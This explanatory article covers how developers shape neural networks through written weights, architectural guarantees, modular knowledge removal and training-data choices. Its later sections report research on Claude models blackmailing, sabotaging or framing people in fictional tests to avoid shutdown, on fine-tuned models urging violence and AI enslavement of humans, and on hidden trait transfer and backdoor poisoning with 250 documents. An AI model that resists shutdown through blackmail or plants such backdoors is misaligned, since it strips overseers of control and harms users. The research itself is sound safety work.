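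When asked for sturdier weights, Astra and another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote weights that tolerated about 10,000 times as much noise. These weights did not hold up better in training, though. PPO's first update also moved them much further, and the success rate of Astra's sturdier networks dropped from 62% to 7%.

Training didn't work on the models' own designs either. Lehmann replaced the weights in the networks Astra had designed with random ones, then trained the networks on the shown levels. The trained networks solved 1% of the withheld levels, compared with 89% with Astra's weights. In nine of the 20 networks, the gradient was zero for at least 99% of the weights at the start, so gradient descent initially couldn't change those weights.

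These results may not hold for other tasks. Only three or four of the six games had written networks that worked well before training, and the games give a reward only for finishing a level, which makes reinforcement learning hard. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) reports more success with a network of 253 weights that steers a tractor. Astra and Claude Fable each started from zero weights and wrote a working controller with the help of 25 simulated test drives. These controllers were a good starting point for gradient descent, possibly because the tractor network uses smooth functions where the game networks use switches, and because a slightly better steering angle gives a slightly better result. The written controllers also steered a real tractor without anyone intervening.

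### Proofs about a written policy

Game scores and test drives measure how a policy behaves, but for small enough tasks a developer can also get guarantees about its properties. Gross does this with probabilistic model checking, which computes the probability that a policy meets a requirement instead of estimating it from sample runs.

The method needs a written model of the environment, which lists its possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state after each action. The policy network picks one action per state. Once those choices are fixed, all that remains is a Markov chain, a system in which each state has set probabilities for what comes next. A program called Storm then goes through every state that the policy can reach and computes the probability of the outcome in question. Suppose that in some state the chosen action reaches the goal with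 probability 0.5, ends in a hole with probability 0.2 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The probability p of eventually reaching the goal from there satisfies

p = 0.5 + 0.3p,

so p is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. Storm handles thousands of connected states in this way, up to a tiny numerical error.

Gross had two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write policies for three small tasks: crossing slippery ice, driving a taxi that has to refuel, and trading a stock. In all 18 runs, the first network achieved the highest probability of success that any policy could. On the ice, that maximum was 0.822, because even with a perfect policy the agent sometimes slips into a hole.

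Gross then added a safety requirement. The taxi must complete two jobs and, until it has done so, must never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. The language models found a policy that meets this requirement with certainty in all six runs. In one run, the first network met the requirement even though it chose the best action in only 37.9% of the possible states. Gross's procedure gave the language model the states where the network went wrong, and the model's corrections raised the figure to 98.4%, but the corrected network met the requirement with probability zero. The first network's mistakes were mostly in states it never reached, whereas the corrected network's few mistakes were in states on its route. After the language model received Storm's result, it repaired the network in one round.

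A proof of this kind covers only what is in the requirement. All six taxi networks that the models wrote for the original task completed two jobs with certainty. When Gross added a third job, four of them completed it with certainty too, and the other two never did.

The proof also doesn't depend on who set the weights. Storm only needs the action the network picks in each state, and researchers had already used the same tool on trained policies. But the whole environment must be written down, and it must be small. Gross's largest environment had 16,496 states. With Kimi K3's vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, there are more than 25 billion possible texts of just two tokens, and nobody has a list of probabilities for what a user will type next. Even for the taxi, the guarantee covers only the taxi in the model, not a real one with a faulty fuel gauge.

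### Tasks without a short program

So a network can be as open to its developer as ordinary code if whoever wrote its weights knew what each one was for. Lehmann suggests that when language models write weights, they first work out a program and then translate it. If that is right, writing weights gives developers the kind of control they already have over code, for tasks where they could have used code. In Lehmann's games, the code was also faster, taking 0.8 milliseconds per move compared with 36 for the networks on the same type of processor.

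Developers mostly train networks for tasks that are hard to reduce to clean rules. *Program-as-Weights* (2026) gives some everyday examples, such as raising an alert when an important line appears in a log, or ranking search results by what the user meant. A programmer can easily write code that finds every line containing the word "error", but it's much harder to write down what makes a line important. In the paper, a network of 4 billion weights turns a plain English description of the task into a small neural component, which a second network runs. The developer writes the description, but whether a given line counts as important depends on the networks' weights.

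Writing a whole language model runs into the same difficulty. Kim (2026) comes closest in *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, which describes a model where code written by a language model fills 97% of the stored data without any training. The code goes through 31.8 billion tokens of text and stores statistics about them in tables. With these tables, the model made noticeably better predictions than a model of the same size without them. But the code only determines what to count, so the numbers in the tables still come from the text. Gradient descent also had to train a network of 103 million weights to use the tables.

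## What the architecture fixes

Some properties of a network hold for every possible set of weights, because the fixed operations around the weights enforce them. A developer can guarantee these properties from the code alone, even though the developer can't yet know which weights training will produce.

The range of the output is an easy case. Suppose a network steers a vehicle, and its last operation is

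angle = 30 · tanh(z),

where z is whatever number the earlier layers produce. The function tanh only takes values between −1 and 1, so the steering angle can never exceed 30 degrees in either direction. Language models end with a similar operation, softmax, which turns a score zᵢ for each token into a probability:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

These probabilities are always positive and always add up to 1, however bad the scores are.

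The architecture also determines the list of possible actions. Astra's Breakout network has six outputs, so no choice of weights could give it a seventh move. A fixed list of outputs restricts a chatbot much less, because its 160,000 tokens can spell out any text. If other software executes some of that text as commands, the chatbot can do anything that software permits.

### Built-in symmetry

Image networks often use a convolution, an operation that applies the same few weights at every position. For example, a convolution with the weights 2 and −1 computes yᵢ = 2xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁, so it turns a row of pixels with the values 0, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0 into the outputs −3, 5, 2, 0, 0. If the pattern moves two pixels to the right, making the row 0, 0, 0, 3, 1, 0, the outputs also move two places to the right and become 0, 0, −3, 5, 2.

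In general, a convolution computes yᵢ = Σₖ wₖ xᵢ₊ₖ. Moving the image by s pixels replaces every xᵢ with xᵢ₋ₛ, so the output at position i becomes

Σₖ wₖ xᵢ₊ₖ₋ₛ = yᵢ₋ₛ,

which is the old output moved by s. This is true for any weights. Mathematicians call such an operation equivariant. If the next layer keeps only the largest output, which is 5 in both rows above, the result doesn't depend on the pattern's position at all. (The guarantee fails where part of the pattern moves off the edge of the image. In networks that save computation by skipping positions, it covers only some shifts.)

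Developers can build in other symmetries too. A molecule has the same energy whichever way it is turned, and an equivariant network can predict exactly the same energy for every orientation. The alternative is data augmentation, training an ordinary network on many rotated copies of each example. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports that when the copies cover every orientation, the ordinary network performs as well on the task as the equivariant one but never becomes exactly symmetric.

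Many developers are content with that. AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, dropped the built-in symmetry of AlphaFold2, and several later systems have done the same. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) attributes the trend to data augmentation, which performs about as well on large datasets and needs simpler code and less computation.

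Other results favour the built-in version. For networks that predict the forces between atoms, *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) found that performance improves faster with scale when the architecture is equivariant, and that penalizing asymmetry in the loss doesn't seem to bring the same benefit. In *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026), augmentation did not reach the target accuracy in cases where the equivariant network did. That comparison was somewhat uneven, because the equivariant network effectively averaged over all transformed versions of each test input, while the other network processed only one.

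Training also can't remove a built-in symmetry that turns out to be wrong. A digit reader that always gives the same output for an image and its upside-down copy can't distinguish a 6 from a 9, no matter how much data it trains on.

### A bound on sensitivity

A developer may also want a guarantee that small changes to the input can't have large effects on the output. The norm of a layer is the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two inputs. The relu function from the previous section never stretches a difference, so in a network with relu neurons only the weights matter. If two layers have norms 2 and 3, then for any inputs x and x′

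‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ 2 · 3 · ‖x − x′‖.

An input change of 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.6. The code can enforce this bound, whatever training does, by scaling down a layer's weights whenever their norm exceeds the limit.

The bound always holds but is often very loose, because it assumes that every layer stretches the same difference as far as it can. With 100 layers of norm 2, it is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, even if the network is quite stable. Transformers combine information from different tokens by an operation called attention, which multiplies parts of the input by each other. Its sensitivity can therefore grow without limit as the inputs grow, like the slope of x². *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes several replacements for standard attention that do have a bound.

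*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, 2025) reports how much accuracy a transformer loses under a guaranteed Lipschitz bound. A model with 145 million weights and a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. The constrained model matched the ordinary one only when the bound was raised to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to guarantee anything useful in practice.

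Even a tight bound would be hard to use for a chatbot, because adding the word "not" to a request changes the text only slightly but should have a large effect on the reply.

### Layers that correct the output

Suppose a network decides how much power each of three stations should supply, and the total has to be 10 megawatts. The network outputs 4, 5 and 3, which is 2 too many. A final layer can subtract an equal share of the excess from each output:

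zᵢ = yᵢ − (Σⱼ yⱼ − 10)/3.

Subtracting two thirds of a megawatt from each station gives 3.33, 4.33 and 2.33 megawatts. The total is now 10, as it would be whatever the network's original outputs were. This plan is also the closest to those outputs of all the plans that total 10.

*Pinet* (2025) applies the same idea to a much larger class of rules. If C(x) is the set of permitted outputs for input x, the final layer returns

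y = argmin over z in C(x) of ‖z − y_raw‖²,

the permitted output nearest to the raw one. The set has to be convex, meaning that any point on a straight line between two permitted outputs is permitted too. It can depend on the input, so the required total could follow the day's demand. For curved constraints, Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, adjust the output repeatedly, each time treating the constraint as if it were straight near the current point. Under certain conditions this gets as close to the constraint as the developer likes. On large problems these corrections can take up most of the network's running time, according to *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening* (2026), which speeds them up by leaving out constraints that are nowhere near their limits.

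Developers can instead penalize violations of a constraint in the loss, which takes fewer resources but doesn't guarantee that the trained network will satisfy the constraint. *Physics-Constrained Neural Surrogate for Domain Growth Prediction in Systems with Conserved Kinetics* (2026) compares a penalty with a correcting layer in a network that predicts how a mixture separates over time, using each prediction as the input for the next. The correcting layer kept the conserved quantity exactly constant at every step, but a penalty alone couldn't guarantee this over long runs.

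Constraints can cost accuracy. Pavšek, Rittig and Mitsos (2026), in *A systematic comparison of hard- and soft-constrained physics-informed molecular machine learning*, trained networks on measurements of 879 substances to predict four properties of boiling liquids. One exact law, the Clapeyron equation, connects the four:

ΔH = (dp/dT) · T · (V_gas − V_liquid).

Here ΔH is the heat needed to vaporize the liquid, p the vapour pressure, T the temperature, and the two V's are volumes. In the constrained version, the network predicts the pressure and the volumes, and the last layer calculates ΔH from them. This version violated the law by about 10⁻¹⁴, compared with a few thousandths for networks with only a penalty.

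Averaged over ten training runs, however, the constrained network's error for ΔH was 0.40 on a logarithmic scale, against 0.10 to 0.12 for the others, so it was typically off by a factor of 2.5 instead of 1.3. The spread between runs was even larger than the average, so a few bad runs probably account for most of the difference, and Pavšek's team conclude that the constrained version can be about as accurate as the others. Its ΔH also depends on the slope of the predicted pressure curve, which can be well off even when the curve is nearly right. The layer guarantees that the four predictions are consistent with each other, but they can still all be wrong.

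In other cases, a constraint improves accuracy because it gives the network correct information it would otherwise have to learn. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) describes a network that modeled a distillation process with lower error when it had a correcting layer.

### How much a network can compute and remember

The architecture limits how much information a language model can use. If a model's context is a million tokens long, nothing before the last million tokens can influence the next one, unless the surrounding program saves notes and puts them back into the context. The weights also can't hold more information than the size of their files allows.

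The architecture also limits the computation per token. Every token in a 60-layer model goes through all 60 layers, whether the user wants the capital of France or a proof. Theorists study this limit by asking which problems a network of fixed depth can solve as the input gets longer. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) sets out the main result, which Merrill and Sabharwal published in 2023. The result covers transformers that have a fixed number of layers and do arithmetic with numbers whose digits may increase only with the logarithm of the input's length. Everything such a transformer computes in a single pass lies in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that may grow with the input. Some of the gates take a majority vote, which lets the circuit count.

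A problem that probably lies outside TC⁰ is working out whether a nested logical formula is true, such as

((true and false) or (true and (false or true))).

The inner brackets have to be evaluated before the outer ones, so deeper nesting requires more sequential steps. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is too weak for this, but *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that theorists widely believe it is.

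Writing out intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, relaxes the limit, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass. A 60-layer model that writes 100 tokens of reasoning can apply up to 6,000 layers in sequence. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that T reasoning steps are enough to simulate any circuit with T gates. With no limit on the number of steps, transformers can carry out any computation a computer can, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the permitted number of steps makes new problems solvable.

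These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) describes a result by Kraus and colleagues about transformers that learn to reason in steps from short examples and must then handle longer ones. Under the result's assumptions about how such models learn and represent positions, everything they can learn this way still lies in TC⁰, although someone who set the weights by hand could make them solve problems outside that class.

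These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so a developer can't use them to rule out that a particular model can evaluate every formula with up to 20 brackets in one pass.

### One architecture, many networks

An architecture defines a family of functions, one for each possible set of weights, and training determines which one the system computes. In Lehmann's puzzle games, networks with the same architecture solved either few or most of the withheld levels, depending on which levels they had trained on.

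To make a property hold across the whole family, developers have to state it in terms of inputs and outputs. This is easy when the property is that the outputs total 10 megawatts. To enforce honesty, a correcting layer would need the set C(x) of honest replies to every possible conversation x, and nobody knows how to specify that set.

Suppose a user asks an assistant when a meeting starts, and the assistant replies "at three". If the calendar it has just read says three o'clock, the reply is honest. If the calendar says four, the reply might be a lie or a misreading, depending on what the network computed internally. Whether the same words are honest or deceptive can also depend on facts outside the conversation.

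A developer could train a second network to judge honesty, and let the last layer pass only replies that this network approves. The architecture would then guarantee that the second network had approved every reply the system gives. The developer would have to measure how often the approved replies are honest.

### Knowledge in removable parts

Developers may be able to control where a network stores what it learns, even if they can't specify what it learns. If all of a model's knowledge about viruses were in one group of weights, a developer could remove that group from the public version and keep it in a version for medical researchers.

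*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to do this during training. It changes the gradient descent step to

w ← w − η · m · ∂L/∂w,

where m is 1 for weights that the current example may change and 0 for all others. If m is 0 everywhere outside the virus group whenever the text is about viruses, such text can change only that group. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero.

Someone has to label the text first, and labels are never complete. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by training a model of 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish and trying to confine Spanish to a small set of weights. In one test they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the Spanish weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens,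 less than 1% of the unlabelled text. This is probably because once labelled examples have made some weights good at Spanish, unlabelled Spanish mostly changes those weights too.

The team then removed biology from a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The model needed 92 million tokens of further training on biology to regain the knowledge. A model that had never seen the articles on biology and related subjects needed the same number, and a model that had learned biology and then been through a standard unlearning method needed a seventh as many. The team's method required about 5% more computation.

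*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes models of up to 5 billion weights with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Removing a module had nearly the same effect as leaving its subject out of the training data, and the developer could combine modules freely. When half the data had no labels, models with modules removed did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. Models trained on data filtered with the same labels did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. Removing modules therefore took away more of the ability than filtering did, but far from all of it. Part of what remained is general language ability, which helps a model predict text on any subject.

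A post about the work, also called *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, adds that larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Roland's team ran the experiments on models with 2 billion and 5 billion weights only once each, and they don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns such a model into a chatbot. Anthropic, which took part in the research, has not used the method in any production model.

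In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) worked with larger models that others had already trained. Each layer in these mixture-of-experts models has many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The researchers added eight experts to each such layer, trained the model to use them for hazardous biology, removed them, and then ran a light unlearning step on the remaining weights. The table shows scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing gets 25%.

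| State of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Added experts removed | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Experts removed, then unlearning step | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Fine-tuned with the experts attached, then experts removed | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| Fine-tuned after the experts were removed | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |

Removing the experts removed only part of the knowledge, since much of it was still in the other weights. But the experts also held a lot of it. Putting them back after the unlearning step raised Qwen3.5's score from 32.4% to 80.8%.

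The last two rows differ in who could do the fine-tuning. The developer can fine-tune with the experts attached, so that they take up most of what the model relearns, and remove them before release. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the experts and can only fine-tune without them, as in the last row. Much of the knowledge then came back, even though the fine-tuning data left out the life sciences. The result was still better than with unlearning alone, where fine-tuning brought Qwen3.5 back to 78.8%.

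Besides subject knowledge, developers can try to confine memorized text and unwanted behaviour to specific parts of a model. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) does this for passages that a model has memorized word for word, though the separation weakened when half of the labels identifying those passages were wrong. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does it for unwanted behaviour. In a model with 8 billion weights, removing the part added to contain the behaviour cut it to nearly zero. But useful skills can also end up in the removed part, and forms of the behaviour that the labels missed can stay in the rest of the network.

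### Named concepts and outside tables

A concept bottleneck fixes where in the network the steps of a decision happen. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) describes the basic design, which dates from 2020. The network first predicts a set of concepts that people understand, and a later part chooses the answer using only those concepts. A bird classifier might predict wing colour and beak shape, then the species. If it gets the wing colour wrong, a person can correct that value, which may change the answer.

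The architecture guarantees that all information passes through the concept layer, but not that the numbers there mean what their labels suggest. Suppose the output for "grey wings" is 0.81 for one species and 0.83 for another. The part of the network after the concept layer can use this difference to identify the species, even though the difference has nothing to do with wings. Researchers call this leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as the accuracy a network has beyond what the true concepts could provide, and notes that correcting a concept in a network with leakage has erratic effects and sometimes makes the answer worse.

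One test for leakage is to shuffle the concepts, retrain the network and see whether it still finds the right answers. If it relied on the concepts' meaning, its accuracy should fall to chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a design that showed no sign of leakage in such tests on two standard sets of small images. But harder tasks need more concepts, and *Concept Flow Models* warns that this raises the risk of leakage.

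Steerling-8B, a language model with 8.4 billion weights, now uses this design too. It has a layer of 33,732 medical concepts, each of which a user can set by hand. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) examines it alongside an ordinary model and concludes that methods applied to a model's internals could not correct its errors, despite nearly perfect internal representations.

A developer can keep individual facts in a database outside the network. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes models that look up facts in such a database as they generate text. During training, the loss excludes the values retrieved from the database, which puts little pressure on the network to memorize them. Deleting an entry then makes the model forget that fact, while its general performance stays the same.

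Kim added a table of this kind to the model whose statistics came from code. Each record holds a subject (such as a person's name), the network's internal activity at the point where the answer should come, and the answer. If the subject appears in the last 64 tokens and the current activity is close enough to the stored activity, the program raises the score of the answer's first token above all others, then does the same for the rest of the answer. With 10,000 new facts in the table, the model correctly answered 99.9% of the questions and 97.4% of their paraphrases, and 98.2% of its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. An earlier attempt to write facts into the model's own statistical tables failed because those tables mostly depend on the last few tokens, which are nearly the same for every question of a given type.

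A developer can read, change or delete any of Kim's records, just as they could the tax rate in a payroll file. But a record is triggered only when its subject appears word for word, so a question about "the woman who runs the company" won't trigger a record filed under her name.

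## What the choice of training data fixes

A language model gets its facts from its training text and its prompt, unless a developer adds an outside table of facts. A developer who wants a medical chatbot to know about a new drug can add articles about the drug to the training data. Keeping a model ignorant of a subject takes more work, because someone has to find the passages about it among hundreds of millions of documents.

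### Leaving a subject out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models ignorant of biology that could help someone build a weapon. They trained several language models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered text. The filter searched each document for words from a list of technical terms. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into the training data. One version of the filter removed every flagged document. A milder version did the same for most of training, but in the last stage it used a small trained classifier to check the flagged documents and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

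A model can score 46% on a standard multiple-choice test of hazardous biology by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing. O'Brien's team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a second test, in which the model had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test. Their scores on unrelated subjects, such as law and history, didn't noticeably fall.

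The larger advantage of filtering was that the missing knowledge was hard to put back. The filtered models still had much less of it than the unfiltered model after up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject. Developers can also suppress knowledge after training, but a few hundred steps of fine-tuning usually undo this. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text restored the knowledge in models that had been through one of the best suppression methods, but it did not add to the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. Suppressed knowledge is probably still in the weights, so fine-tuning only has to make it accessible again, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning.

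Filtering whole documents is crude, since an article about farming may contain one sentence about a dangerous pathogen. A model can learn from such fragments, as GPT-2 did when it picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They used a classifier to mark the medical phrases in each text, then either left those tokens out of the training loss or replaced them with a blank.

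The largest model had 1.8 billion weights. When the medical tokens in its training data were blanked out, it predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about one 30th. Both gaps were wider in larger models. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. They were slightly worse at biology but no worse at other subjects. Restoring the lost knowledge took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as in a model treated with a standard unlearning method.

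Filtering a subject out of the training data can make it easier to train a model to refuse questions about that subject. Rathi and Radford gave the same refusal training to an unfiltered model and to one trained with medical tokens blanked out. The filtered model refused medical questions twice as often and still answered ordinary ones. It only had to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is fairly easy. The filtered models did struggle to tell neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would have trouble getting one to refuse questions about infectious disease but still answer those about neurology.

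Filtering the training data does nothing about the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in front of the question, the filtered models answered well. Such a model can therefore use a dangerous paper if a search tool finds it one. Suppression after training reduced this ability, but no defence the team tested withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. (A company that keeps its weights private could turn this to its advantage, by withholding a subject from the model and connecting it to a database on that subject only for users it trusts.)

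O'Brien's team also tried training on false information about pathogens, hoping this would make a model even less useful to an attacker than leaving the information out. They had a language model rewrite a separate collection of biology papers with errors and trained on the results. This often raised scores on the hazardous biology test. The team suspects that the fake papers made the model familiar enough with biology to guess well, and that the errors, written separately for each document, did not form a coherent false account.

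Commercial filtering is often less targeted. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent language model whose developers removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content from the training data, and left detecting individual kinds of harm to future versions.

### Narrow examples and broad conduct

Developers also use data to show a model how to behave. The model usually learns the behaviour in the examples, but it can also learn many other things from them.

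Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. Every answer in the data was code with a security hole that the answer didn't mention. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested hiring a hitman to a user who had had enough of their husband, and it claimed that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned in this way, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The team calls this effect emergent misalignment.

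Betley's team used three control models to narrow down the cause. One was trained on secure code, and another was trained to comply with harmful requests. The third was trained on the same insecure code as the misaligned model, but with requests that explicitly asked for a security hole, for example for teaching purposes. None of the three became misaligned to a similar degree. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the result, and the team suggests that the apparent intent behind the answers makes the difference.

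Turner, Soligo and colleagues report that experts surveyed before the effect was first published had not expected anything like it. Using their own data sets, such as one of bad medical advice, they produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. Betley's team also found it in a model that had only been pretrained, so it doesn't depend on the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

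A network that gave bad advice only about medicine would also fit the medical examples. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) shows that a network can learn this narrow behaviour if the loss includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model's output probabilities. Without the penalty, training tends to find the general version, which gets a lower loss and is less sensitive to small disturbances. The developer's examples fit both versions, so which one the network learns depends on properties of the network that nobody selected for this purpose.

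The 20% rate holds for one model on one set of questions, and such rates depend heavily on how they are measured. In Betley's experiments, asking for answers as Python code raised the rate in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed fine on plain questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that two models with the same rate on Betley's eight main questions can misbehave in different ways.

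### Explaining good conduct

In Betley's third control, stating a purpose for the code changed what the model learned from it. Training on good examples can also work better when the examples include reasons.

Anthropic had a practical need for this because its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three fictional scenarios in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time on average.

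The team first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated transcripts with an extra instruction to reason carefully about ethics and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant in these transcripts still resisted every time but also discussed its values, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. With almost three times as much data, the rate fell to about 1%.

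Another data set did equally well with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, although it looked much less like the test. In it, the user has the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, so most of the benefit depended on the quality of the answers.

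The constitution is Anthropic's account of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The version the company published in January 2026 mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, with firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Besides using the constitution to improve transcripts, Kutasov's team had language models write documents about it in the style of ordinary pretraining text, along with stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Documents also taught the constitution's content better than conversations containing the same information, and the team doesn't fully understand why.

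The researchers think that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what its pretraining text suggests an AI would do, and that text includes science fiction in which AIs often behave badly. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also supports it, with evidence that the ordinary amount of text about AI in pretraining data already affects how aligned a model is.

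Training directly on the test scenarios produced good scores, but it made those scores a weaker guide to behavior in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios of this kind and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the broader methods. The blackmail test alone would have given a developer little reason to prefer either model.

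Other evidence suggests that these gains aren't limited to blackmail. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems propose the training data and methods. The best proposals significantly reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, while largely preserving the model's general skill. The improvements carried over to tests the systems had not optimised for.

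Owain Evans, who worked on the insecure code experiments, thinks that narrow good training may generalise as broadly as narrow bad training, according to a summary of an interview with him by Qureshi. The summary also gives an example of what current methods miss. When users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, it gave lower estimates if they mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, but not if they mentioned Google or OpenAI.

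Kutasov's team notes that its tests cover a limited number of scenarios and that its methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks whose reward encourages cheating. After training on the constitution, the models gave somewhat different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

### Traits that the data don't mention

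A developer can judge whether an ethical explanation is good by reading it, but some training data affect a system's behavior without containing anything a reader could judge.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the set-up. A teacher model told to be obsessed with cats, for example, continues lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student model then trains on the lists without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud's team found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and a Qwen model with about 7 billion weights.

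The teacher and the student have to share a starting model. A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose the student has weights w and the teacher is a copy with slightly different weights, w + d. For a given input, let g be the gradient of the output. The two outputs then differ by about g·d, which means multiplying the matching entries of g and d and adding up the products. A training step that makes the student imitate the teacher on this input changes the student's weights by

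η (g·d) g.

With two weights, d = (3, −1), g = (1, 2) and η = 0.1, the step is (0.1, 0.2), and the remaining difference between teacher and student is (2.9, −1.2). The second weight has moved away from the teacher's, but the total distance has shrunk from 3.16 to 3.14. Small enough steps can never increase this distance, whatever the input is. Imitating the teacher on lists of numbers therefore draws the student towards the teacher's weights, and the teacher's taste in animals may come with them. If the student starts from unrelated weights, d is large and the approximation fails. (In the cat experiment, the teacher differs from the student by an instruction and not by its weights, so the calculation is only a rough guide to that case.)

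Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) saw a trait pass through number lists when they trained all the weights of a small model, but in most of those runs it disappeared later in training. The trait also failed to pass when they used plain gradient descent instead of the usual refined version. A developer may choose such settings for speed or cost without considering the model's behavior.

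### A few hundred documents

Much pretraining text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker could publish text there to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The attacker's share of the text shrinks as training sets grow, which might make such an attack harder.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack barely depended on the model's size. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and tried to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, which made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest models. When the team fine-tuned a model that was already trained, success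 again depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data.

This may not be true of every kind of poison. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that gives a model a hidden fondness for something. Its success depended on the share of poisoned examples, and a mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with twice as many of each. Model size may also matter. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, which covers 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights, reports that larger models learn harmful behaviour from less exposure to it.

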